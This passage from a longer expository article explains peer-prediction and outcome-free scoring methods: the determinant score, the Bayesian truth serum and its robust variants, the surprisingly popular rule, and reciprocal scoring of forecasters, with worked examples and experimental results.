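The argument holds even if Y is a dishonest report, provided the peer also uses a uniform strategy and the two don't communicate. Honesty is therefore a best reply to any uniform strategy, and game theorists call a method with this property dominantly truthful. The definition also requires honesty to do strictly better than uninformative answering when the others are honest, since otherwise a flat fee would qualify. Kong points out that even under a dominantly truthful method, some other set of strategies can pay everybody more than honesty does.

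Nobody can observe mutual information directly, and estimates from a few questions are badly biased. Suppose two readers answer two questions and the organiser calculates mutual information from the observed frequencies. If each reader's answers happen to differ between the questions, the two sets of answers look perfectly related and the score is 0.69. Otherwise it is zero. Readers who toss coins score 0.69 a quarter of the time and average 0.17, while honest readers in the fabrication example, who mostly say "no", average 0.12.

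No method of estimating mutual information from finitely many questions can make the score exactly right on average. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected value of any score computed from k questions is a polynomial of degree at most k in the probabilities of the answer pairs. Mutual information contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee is exact only with infinitely many questions.

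### The determinant score

Kong solved this problem in 2019 by replacing mutual information with a polynomial. For yes-or-no questions, the organiser counts the questions where both the reader and the peer say "yes" (a), only the reader does (b), only the peer does (c), and both say "no" (d). The organiser arranges these counts in a matrix, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, whose determinant is ad − bc. The determinant is positive when the two tend to agree, negative when they tend to disagree, and zero on average when their answers are unrelated.

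The organiser splits the questions into two groups of at least two questions each, computes a determinant for each group and multiplies the results:

score = (a₁d₁ − b₁c₁) × (a₂d₂ − b₂c₂)

For example, two readers who answer 20 questions might produce these counts:

| | a: both "yes" | b: only the reader "yes" | c: only the peer "yes" | d: both "no" | ad − bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 questions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
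| Last 10 questions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The score is 11 × 4 = 44. The organiser divides this by 90 × 90, which gives 0.0054, to make it comparable with scores from different numbers of questions. Each 90 is the number of ordered pairs of questions in a group of ten, 10 × 9. Honest readers in the fabrication example average (0.1 × 0.58 − 0.16 × 0.16)² = 0.0010, so this pair scored above average by luck. If either reader always says "no", both determinants are zero, and so is the score.

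Multiplying the determinants from two separate groups avoids the bias that ruined the estimate of mutual information. Squaring a single determinant would reward chance patterns, because the square of a random error is positive. The errors in separate groups are independent, so their positive and negative products cancel on average. People who consistently disagree still earn a positive score, so the organiser doesn't have to know in advance whether people agree. In an example of Kong's, two people with opposite tastes get determinants of −6 and −4, which multiply to a score of 24.

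Garbling her signals can't raise a reader's expected score. With two possible answers, suppose she reports "yes" with probability s after a "yes" signal and with probability t after a "no" signal. This strategy multiplies the determinant by (s − t) and her expected score by (s − t)², which can't exceed 1 and equals 1 only if she is always honest or always reverses her answers. If she reports half of her "yes" signals as "no" and is honest about her "no" signals, then s is 0.5 and t is 0, so her expected score is a quarter of what it would be if she were always honest.

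The peer's strategy adds another factor of the same kind. Honesty is therefore a best reply to any uniform strategy, and when everyone reports honestly, they score at least as high as under any other combination of strategies. When at least one informative peer is honest, honesty scores strictly higher than any other strategy except consistently relabelling the answers. The method needs two people and at least 2C questions, where C is the number of possible answers to each question, so yes-or-no questions require at least four.

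Four questions are enough for the theorem but give a very weak incentive. In the fabrication example, honest readers who answer four questions score zero about 97% of the time, +1 about 1.6% of the time and −1 about 1.2% of the time. Their average is positive, but too small for most people to notice. The incentive is stronger when the answers are evenly balanced and the signals are good, and more questions make the score less noisy. Kong's score also depends on which questions go into which group. Aznag and colleagues found that averaging it over every possible order of the questions gives the lowest variance that any unbiased version can have for that number of questions.

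### The smallest number of questions

Aznag and colleagues also proved that no score can do the same with fewer than four questions. They require that garbling never raises the expected score, whatever the relation between the two people's signals, and that unrelated answers score zero on average. With three questions or fewer, the only score that meets both conditions has an expected value of zero for everyone. With four or five yes-or-no questions, every score that meets them estimates the same quantity as the determinant score, or a constant multiple of it. With six questions, other scores also meet them, such as one that is somewhat higher when people use one answer much more often than the other. If the number of questions can vary at random, the average can be as low as three, but some people may then have to answer many more.

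*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extended the result to any number of answers. When both people choose among n answers, 2n questions are necessary as well as sufficient, so a five-star scale takes ten questions. If one person rates on a five-star scale and the other answers yes or no, no finite number of questions gives the five-star rater a positive expected payment under these conditions. An organiser using such a method should therefore offer everyone the same set of answers.

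Extra answers cause trouble even when the sets are the same. In an example based on a matrix of Kong's, two people choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure". When both answer "yes" or "no", they agree three times as often as they disagree, but when one answers "not sure", the other is equally likely to give any of the three answers. The determinant of the three-by-three matrix is then zero, so honest people earn nothing on average despite their agreement. Kong proved that every finite-question score meeting the conditions has this flaw. Correlated agreement would pay them, but only because the organiser knows or has estimated which answers tend to occur together.

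Dasgupta and Ghosh needed only two questions because they assumed a certain relationship between answers and offered a weaker guarantee. Zheng, Yu and Chen also studied the limits of these methods in 2021. According to Kong, their impossibility results depend on geometric conditions on particular families of probability distributions, whereas Kong's bounds apply to methods that must work for every distribution.

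The guarantees differ enough that an organiser should compare them before choosing a method:

| Method | What the organiser must know | Guarantee for honest reporting | Yes-or-no questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 rule | How each answer changes the probability of a peer's "yes" | A strict equilibrium, though another may pay more | 1 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That honest answers are positively correlated | An equilibrium that no other set of strategies outpays | 2 |
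| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of answers go together | An equilibrium that no other set of strategies outpays | 2, or infinitely many if the organiser must learn the pairs |
| Mutual information | Nothing about how answers are related | A best reply to any uniform strategy | Infinitely many |
| Determinant score | Nothing about how answers are related | A best reply to any uniform strategy, and no set of strategies pays more | 4 |

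Requiring a uniform strategy leaves out a participant who adjusts one answer in light of her others, for instance to make a quarter of them "yes". Kong cites a 2026 proof that such adjustments don't help under the determinant score when the other participants use uniform strategies.

### What the scores measure

All these methods reward a statistical relation between one person's answers and another's. Liu and Chen object that a peer score therefore doesn't reflect a report's true quality. For example, two readers who believed the same rumor can score as high as two who detected fabrication.

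Under conditional independence, only the truth can make answers go together, and peer scores then carry information about accuracy. Write e1 for how often a reader says "no" when the truth is "yes", and e0 for how often she says "yes" when the truth is "no". With P for the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", the underlying determinant for two readers is

P(1 − P) × (1 − e1 − e0 of the first reader) × (1 − e1 − e0 of the second)

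In the fabrication example this is 0.09 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0324. A reader with a larger 1 − e1 − e0 therefore scores higher against the same peer. Kong proved that when at least three people give informative answers, the difference between two people's expected scores is proportional to the difference in the quality of their answers. For yes-or-no questions, this quality is (1 − e1 − e0)² times a constant. The third person is needed because two readers scored only against each other always get the same score.

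This score is statistically valid without outcomes, but it measures how well a reader's answers separate fabricated studies from sound ones, which differs from ordinary accuracy. One reader might miss half of the fabricated studies and never raise a false alarm. Another might catch every fabricated study but also accuse half of the sound ones. Both have 1 − e1 − e0 = 0.5 and get the same expected score, although if one study in ten is fabricated, the first is right 95% of the time and the second 55%. The score doesn't reflect which kind of mistake does more harm. A reader who reverses every answer also gets full marks, so the organiser needs some other reason to believe that "yes" means yes.

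### Why most methods ask for signals rather than probabilities

Liu and Chen distinguish asking people for their signals from asking for their predictions, and note that peer prediction has concentrated on signals. A forecaster who says "yes" could think the probability is 30% or 90%. To convert the "yes" into a probability with Bayes' rule, the organiser must know the prior and the error rates. In the fabrication example, the result is 0.308.

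Asking for probabilities directly causes problems for methods based on correlation, partly because there are so many possible answers. Forecasts in whole percentages can take 101 values, so by Kong's bound a dominantly truthful method would need at least 202 questions. Even with 202 questions, the determinant score would be zero unless both forecasters used each of the 101 values exactly once in each half of the questions.

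The other problem, which would remain even with unlimited questions, is that a score based only on mutual information doesn't measure calibration. It rewards forecasts for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, whether or not the stated probabilities are right. For example, a forecaster might halve all her probabilities, reporting 0.4 when she believes 0.8 and 0.1 when she believes 0.2. Anyone who knew she did this could recover the originals, so the mutual information with her peer's answers is unchanged. A Brier score, by contrast, would penalise her for being badly calibrated.

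An organiser can avoid the first problem by grouping forecasts, for example into those above and below 10%. In the fabrication example this loses no information, since honest readers report only 0.308 or 0.027. With more varied evidence, the same grouping would put forecasts of 11% and 95% together. When answers are long texts, even counting pairs is impossible, so Qiu and colleagues use their expert model's predictions instead.

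Some methods ask for probabilities. According to Liu and colleagues, Kong and Schoenebeck designed a method for sets of similar questions that makes honest forecasting an equilibrium, though not a best reply to every uniform strategy. To check the probabilities, an organiser needs a reference whose relation to the outcome is known or can be estimated, because correlation between forecasters doesn't show whether their forecasts are calibrated.

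## Asking each person to predict the others: the Bayesian truth serum

The 2005 peer-prediction rule can score a single question, but only if the organiser knows how much one reader's "yes" raises the chance of another's. The Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004 by the MIT professor Dražen Prelec, gets this information from the readers. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer.

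### The two questions and the score

In the fabrication example, the organiser would ask every reader:

1. Did you see signs that the data are fabricated, yes or no?
2. What percentage of the other readers will say "yes"?

The first question is about signs of fabrication because even a reader who saw them puts the probability of fabrication at only 31%. If the organiser asked for a best guess about whether there was fabrication, every reader would say "no".

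A person who gives answer k then receives

score = log(x_k / g_k) + the sum over all answers j of x_j × log(y_j / x_j)

Here x is the actual share of people giving an answer, y is the share this person predicted, and g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (the exponential of their average logarithm). The first term, the information score, is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

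Suppose many people read the study and all answer honestly. Readers who saw "yes" predict that 38.5% of the others will say "yes", and readers who saw "no" predict 21.6%. The information scores depend on the truth:

| The study is | Actual share of "yes" | Mean predicted share of "yes" | Information score for "yes" | Information score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 0.80 | 0.343 | +0.85 | −1.17 |
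| Sound | 0.20 | 0.243 | −0.19 | +0.07 |

A reader who saw "yes" gives the first row a probability of 0.308. Her expected score is 0.308 × 0.85 − 0.692 × 0.19 = +0.13 if she answers honestly and −0.31 if she lies. A reader who saw "no" expects +0.04 from honesty and −0.17 from lying. Readers who saw "yes" therefore do best by reporting it, even though they, like everyone else, expect it to be the minority answer.

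This works because people use their own view as evidence about other people's. A reader who saw "yes" expects 38.5% of the others to agree with her. She also knows that readers who saw "no" will predict a lower figure, so she expects the average prediction to be about 28%, which she considers an underestimate. A reader who saw "no" expects 78% to say "no" and the average prediction to be 75%, so she too expects her own answer to be surprisingly common.

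Under the method's assumptions, the total score also measures accuracy. If the study is fabricated, an honest "yes" reader scores 0.49 in total and an honest "no" reader scores −1.95. The gap of 2.43 is the logarithm of 0.308/0.027, which is exactly how far apart the ordinary log scores of their two probabilities would be if the organiser knew the truth. The same holds if the study is sound. In a large population of honest people, the truth serum therefore ranks them as a proper score would, without anyone having seen the outcome.

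### What the method assumes

Prelec proved that honest answers and honest predictions form a strict equilibrium under three assumptions. First, everyone has the same prior, which the organiser doesn't have to know. Second, the signals are exchangeable, which here means that every reader's evidence is equally reliable and their errors are conditionally independent. Third, the population is large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the shares.

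These assumptions imply that people who give the same answer also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, concede that in practice their predictions vary considerably. They argue that the method mainly depends on a weaker condition, that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. A lot of evidence supports this. In a 1977 experiment, for example, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign thought more of their fellow students would be willing than unwilling students did. An expert who considers her own evidence unusual might not reason this way, and then the incentive to answer truthfully disappears.

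Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone says "no" and predicts that everyone else will, all scores are zero. Honest readers do no better on average, because information and prediction scores always sum to zero across the group.

### Small groups

With few people, the truth serum can reward lying. Its version for finite groups adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Each comparison also leaves out the person being scored and one peer. With three readers, only one real answer remains, so the share of "yes" is one third if that answer is "no" and two thirds if it is "yes". An honest reader who answers "no" predicts 22%, and one who answers "yes" predicts 38%, so "yes" is always more common than predicted. A reader who saw "no" expects an information score of −0.26 per peer if she answers "no" and +0.46 if she answers "yes".

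Witkowski and Parkes (2014) point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of a 2012 paper, that the number of people the original serum needs depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. Their robust version works with any group of three or more, as long as the question has only two possible answers. It collects the same two replies from each person but combines them differently.

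To score a reader, the organiser takes a second reader's prediction, y, and moves it up if the first reader said "yes" or down if she said "no". It moves by y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller, so the result stays between 0 and 1. The organiser then calculates two Brier losses against a third reader's answer, one for this adjusted prediction and one for the first reader's own prediction. The first reader's payment is 2 minus the sum of the two losses.

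Suppose the second reader saw "no" and predicted 0.216. The first reader's "yes" would raise this prediction to 0.432, and her "no" would lower it to 0. If she saw "yes", the two readers' signals together give a probability of 0.26 that the third says "yes", which is closer to 0.432. If she saw "no", that probability is 0.204, which is slightly closer to 0. Under the Brier loss, the prediction closer to the probability always has the lower expected loss, so she does best by being honest.

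The argument works for any prior. The second reader's prediction rests on one signal, so adding a "yes" must raise the probability and adding a "no" must lower it. Averaging over what the second reader might have seen, a reader who saw "yes" expects a loss on this part of the score of 0.243 from honesty and 0.385 from lying. A reader who saw "no" expects a loss of 0.216 from honesty and 0.266 from lying.

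Payments under the robust version stay between 0 and 2, whereas under the original a person can lose an unlimited amount by predicting 0% for an answer that somebody gives. The organiser can also score people in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers before the next group starts. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the approach to questions with more than two answers.

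Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick published in 2019, is easier to explain to participants. Each person gives an answer and a prediction, and her payment combines her own prediction score with the average prediction score of the others who chose her answer. She should choose the answer whose supporters she expects to predict best. A reader who saw "yes" expects the best predictors to be the others who saw "yes", because they share her evidence. If the organiser scores predictions by their Brier loss against a random peer's answer, this reader expects her group's loss to be 0.237 if she says "yes" and 0.265 if she says "no". The 2005 rule produced the same two numbers, but it required the organiser to calculate the predictions.

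### Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

Organisers can also use the same replies to help decide which answer is right, not just to score people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outvoted. Since nearly everyone predicts a large majority for "yes", the actual majority is smaller than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. When the same people judge whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" wins with a larger share of the vote than they predicted.

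Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of each question in which everyone reasons perfectly from a shared prior:

| | Philadelphia model | Columbia model |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
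| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no rule based on them alone can get both questions right. The predictions differ because people know how the vote would go if each answer were true. In the Philadelphia model, 95% would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. Nobody is sure which is true, so every prediction falls between those two numbers, and the actual "yes" vote of 67% is lower than all of them.

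The surprisingly popular rule beats the majority when the evidence for the wrong answer is widely known and the evidence for the right one is not. Suppose readers spot 40% of fabricated studies and wrongly accuse 2% of sound ones. The majority then answers "no" to whether a study is fabricated, every time. But when a study is fabricated, 40% say "yes" and the average prediction is only 14%, so the rule correctly answers "yes". When a study is sound, 2% say "yes" and the average prediction is 5%, so the rule answers "no". If readers are right 80% of the time whatever the truth, as in the original example, a large majority is already correct and the rule adds nothing.

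Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers:

- Three groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students, judged 50 statements about state capitals.
- 39 online workers answered 80 general knowledge questions.
- 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, using 80 images in total.
- 20 art professionals and 20 graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

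Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. Every state capital statement named the state's largest city, which tends to produce the mistake that the rule corrects. On general knowledge, the online workers mostly predicted splits close to 50:50, which makes the rule behave like a majority vote. With art, people assumed that expensive works are rare, so a $100,000 piece had only a 10% chance that a majority of professionals would price it above $30,000. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify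 a work as above $30,000 from 50% to about 25%.

None of these items was a forecast, and the rule can only find the answer that the group's evidence supports. If that evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong. Prelec and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence". They also warn that people who want an answer to win can predict that few others will choose it, and recommend paying participants according to their truth serum scores to discourage this.

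### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying, careless or mistaken. The table gives the share of these invented items that people claimed to recognise. Some participants were paid according to their truth serum scores, some got a bonus of 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, and some got both.

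| Experiment | Neither | Bonus only | Truth serum only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 people, scores shown at the end | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| 117 students, payment shown after each item | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Recognition of real items barely changed under the truth serum, so people weren't simply saying "no" more often. The scores also identified careless or dishonest individuals fairly well. Among students paid only by the truth serum in the second experiment, total information scores correlated at 0.69 with a measure of how well they told real items from invented ones.

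The formula works only when participants are mostly honest. In the first experiment, people in the bonus-only group claimed to know invented items so often that such a claim would have earned a positive information score. The truth serum also cannot correct an honest mistake that many people share. Even among students paid according to it, 54% said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that resembles "interjection".

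Prelec and two colleagues used the method on a more sensitive subject in a survey published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The researchers told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by the truth serum. They told the other group only that they would make a donation.

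Admissions of stopping data collection early after getting the desired result rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Most other practices showed little difference. Higher admission rates suggest more honesty, since few people would falsely confess, but the researchers could not check individual answers.

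In both studies, people paid by the truth serum were also told that honest answers would earn more. The psychologists got a link to Prelec's article in *Science* rather than an explanation of the formula. Participants in the first recognition experiment saw no scores until they had finished, so they can only have been responding to the promise.

Weaver and Prelec tried to isolate the formula's effect in a third experiment. They paid 27 people for each answer using the scores from the second experiment, without explaining the payments or mentioning honesty. These participants claimed to recognise 19% of invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's group that was not paid for honesty and 13% in its truth serum group. They also claimed fewer as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. The sample is small and the comparison is between separate experiments,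 but the result suggests that payments can change behavior without the message about honesty if people see them after each answer. When an organiser calculates scores only after a survey closes, the message probably accounts for most of the effect.

Another test found no effect at all. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite a large online study by Frank and colleagues from 2017 as a validation of the method, but they failed to replicate a more recent result. They recruited 706 people in the UK to answer seven questions on topics such as torture and determinism, and assigned them to four groups:

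- People in the control group received a flat payment.
- Another group could also earn a bonus for "quality", with no mention of the truth serum.
- A third group predicted other people's answers alongside their own, without a bonus.
- The last group had the predictions, the bonus and the truth serum's message about honesty.

Answers in the truth serum group did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven questions. Comparisons between the other groups were mixed, with some weak evidence that making predictions changes people's own answers. The study could have missed small effects, and it measured only whether answers changed, not whether they became more honest. Anonymous participants may also have little reason to lie about determinism, in which case the truth serum would have had no dishonest answers to correct.

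The best evidence for the truth serum comes from cases where people were tempted to exaggerate. Most participants can't check the formula themselves, so they have to trust the organiser. Lehmann suggests that simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and apply.

### Using the truth serum for probabilities

The truth serum needs a short list of answers, so an organiser can again group probabilities into ranges, such as below 5%, 5% to 20% and above 20%. Each forecaster then chooses one range and predicts how many others will choose each. A few wide ranges work better than many narrow ones, because every range needs enough forecasters for its share to be informative.

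With a small panel, the organiser can instead ask a series of yes-or-no questions and score each with the robust version. For example, the organiser could ask whether, given current evidence, the probability is above 5%, then whether it is above 20%, then 50%. If "yes" is surprisingly popular for 5% and 20% but not for 50%, the group's evidence points to a probability between 20% and 50%.

Neither approach fully satisfies the theorems' assumption that people who give the same answer make the same prediction about how others will answer. A forecaster who believes 21% and one who believes 95% both say that the probability is above 20%, but they will probably expect different numbers of people to agree with them.

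A third possibility is to keep the original question about signs and calculate the probabilities from the replies. Write a for the share of "yes" that "yes" readers predict (0.385), b for the share that "no" readers predict (0.216) and x for the actual share (0.80, if the study is fabricated). The organiser can then calculate:

- m = b / (1 − a + b) = 0.26, the share of "yes" that people expected before reading the study
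- v = m × (a − m) = 0.0324, the variance of that share
- P = v / (v + (x − m)²) = 0.10, the prior probability of whichever answer turned out to be true

Because x is larger than m, that answer is "yes". Bayes' rule then gives a "yes" reader a probability of P × x / m = 0.308, and a "no" reader 0.027. The organiser has recovered both forecasts without knowing the base rate or the error rates. But the calculation assumes a large population and perfect predictions. If "yes" readers predicted 0.45 instead of 0.385, the first probability would be 0.43.

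*Collective Revelation* proposes a mechanism for expert estimates, such as how common a disease is. The paper presents it as the first to reward honesty without needing an outcome while giving more weight to better-informed experts.

Like a score based on mutual information, the truth serum doesn't measure whether stated probabilities are calibrated. If all readers doubled their probabilities and everyone expected this, the shares and predictions would stay the same, and so would every score.

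## Scoring against other forecasters: reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets

The truth serum works best with a short list of answers, but policy-makers often need a number, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. An organiser can ask forecasters for that number directly and score their answers against the forecasts of a well-chosen panel or the last forecast in a market, but the scores are only as good as those reference forecasts.

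### Two panels that predict each other

Karger and colleagues call their version reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two panels that can't communicate, and asks both panels the same questions. Each forecaster's payment depends on the squared distance between her forecast and the other panel's median. Using the median keeps a few extreme forecasts from distorting the benchmark. The organiser can score everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

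Because the method needs no outcome, the organiser can ask about causes directly. Forecasters predict COVID-19 deaths as things stand, then predict deaths if the government imposed a mask mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. The difference is an estimate of the mandate's effect. This wording avoids the problem with ordinary conditional forecasts, in which a mandate is also a sign that the epidemic is going badly.

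### Does matching a panel reward honesty?

Karger and colleagues first consider a simple game in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too, so 500 million is the only equilibrium as long as the prize is worth the effort.

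This argument doesn't carry over well to real panels. It assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, so nobody has private evidence. It also relies on a prize that requires unanimous agreement. When payment depends on a panel's median, one diligent forecaster among twelve hardly moves the median, and a panel that has settled on 100 million can stay there.

Karger and colleagues also offer a model in which each forecaster receives a private signal that is noisy but correct on average. She cares partly about being right and partly about the payment for matching the others. In this model, she will report her signal. But the model assumes a flat prior, meaning that forecasters consider every possible answer equally likely before receiving their signals. Her signal is then her best estimate both of the truth and of what the others will say.

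Real forecasters usually share a starting point. Suppose they have all read a projection of 300,000 deaths, and each forecaster's own research is just as reliable as the projection. A forecaster whose research points to 360,000 should believe 330,000, halfway between the two. She expects the other forecasters' research to point to 330,000 on average. But if they are honest, they will also move only halfway from the projection, so their forecasts will average 315,000. If she is paid only for matching their forecasts, she should report 315,000. If the others reason the same way, she should report 307,500, and further rounds of this reasoning lead everyone back to 300,000.

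To see what happens when forecasters also care about the truth, write w for the weight that each puts on her own signal and a for the share of her motivation that concerns the truth. The rest, 1 − a, concerns matching. In equilibrium,

w = a × 1/2 + (1 − a) × w/2, which gives w = a / (1 + a)

| Share of motivation that concerns the truth (a) | Weight on her own signal (w) | Report if her research points to 360,000 |
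|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 330,000 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 320,000 |
| 1/10 | 1/11 | 305,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 300,000 |

If the score weights truth and matching equally, forecasters put a third of the weight on their own evidence, whereas an honest report would put half. If they are paid only for matching, they all report the projection and the organiser learns nothing new. They could also all report some other number, since identical reports always match, but the projection is the obvious choice. Waggoner and Chen show the same tendency in output agreement, where players fall back on common knowledge.

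In the model, a larger prize also leads forecasters to do more research, because better evidence helps them predict what others have found. That incentive disappears too if everyone reports the projection.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that private information could be a problem, and recommend large teams that share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read an untranslated article, and each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. A team of 50 would miss it only 0.5% of the time, so she has good reason to use the article in her forecast. A team of twelve, the size the researchers used, would miss it 28% of the time.

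Sharing also helps in the model. If twelve teammates pool signals that are each as reliable as the projection, they would put 12/13 of the weight on their evidence if they reported honestly. If they care equally about truth and matching, they put 6/7 on it. That is much closer to the honest weight than without sharing, where they put 1/3 on their evidence instead of 1/2. But if they care only about matching, the equilibrium weight is still zero.

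To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges reward the best written explanations. They expect strong track records to reassure forecasters that the other panel isn't biased. These measures mostly give forecasters more reason to care about the truth. The payment for matching still rewards reporting the common starting point, so honest reporting depends on recruiting people who want to be right.

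### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as well when scored against a panel as when scored against the actual outcomes. In June 2021 they asked 1,479 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They excluded people who rushed, failed comprehension or attention checks, or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 in three randomly assigned groups.

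| Group | Who won the five $100 prizes | People | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Brier | Those closest to the actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal | Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

Errors are measured from the control group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation. The medians are negative because a few very bad forecasters raised the average. The panel's 17 superforecasters, people who performed in the top 2% of earlier forecasting tournaments, had a median error of −0.87.

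Both scored groups did better than the control group, and the small difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). This doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well, because the reciprocal group's mean error was 0.06 higher than the Brier group's, with a standard error of about 0.07. The Brier group's mean error was only 0.18 lower than the control group's, so reciprocal scoring might reduce error by much less than Brier scoring does.

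Participants also gave a range for each quantity, by stating the values they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03) on the sum of the squared distances between these five values and the outcome. This measure isn't proper, because a forecaster would minimise her expected error by giving her average estimate five times. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions, which would worsen its score on this measure even if its ranges were better calibrated.

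A more important limitation is that Karger and colleagues paid the superforecasters for accuracy on the real outcomes, although the instructions told the reciprocal group that the superforecasters' scores depended on matching one another. The experiment therefore tested whether people try as hard to match an accurate panel as to predict the truth. It did not test two panels scored only against each other, as they would be when a question never resolves. In the model above, the reference panel's reports shrink toward the common starting point when its members are also trying to match someone. Paying them for real accuracy prevents this.

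### Ranking COVID-19 policies

In their second study, Karger and colleagues did use two panels that predicted each other. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters and gave them two weeks to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The forecasters worked alone for four days before they could see and discuss their teammates' forecasts. The table gives some of the teams' combined estimates for 2020.

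| Policy | Median estimate of deaths prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and three-week stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

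The forecasters seem to have thought carefully about these estimates. The separate effects of the three measures in the first row add up to 64,750 prevented deaths, but the forecasters expected the combination to prevent fewer, presumably because masks matter less when people stay at home.

The two teams also ranked the policies similarly, with correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable results. But the teams were paid to agree and had access to the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could have agreed just as closely on a wrong ranking.

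The teams' forecasts of total deaths without any new policy could be checked, and they were much too low even though the teams agreed with each other. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual total was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September 2021, the total for that year was already almost 317,000. Two forecasts of one epidemic are a small sample, and a forecaster can underestimate an epidemic but still rank policies correctly.

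Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 regions in Europe found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the forecasts, as does the weak evidence for contact tracing in other studies. However, the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may explain the difference, but it also shows that the later studies match the questions only loosely, which leaves the agreements open to doubt too.

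In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the difference at 15% on average. Seven forecasters said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and three mentioned information they thought the other team lacked. The theory predicts that forecasters will depart from their beliefs in both ways, though most seem to have resisted doing so.

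### Using reciprocal scoring for existential risks

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for existential risks. A tournament that asks about an event decades away would also ask each forecaster to predict another team's median answer, and the forecaster would get feedback on that prediction within days. Karger and his colleagues call these scores a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only if they prove useful, for example by making forecasts less erratic or by predicting observable outcomes.

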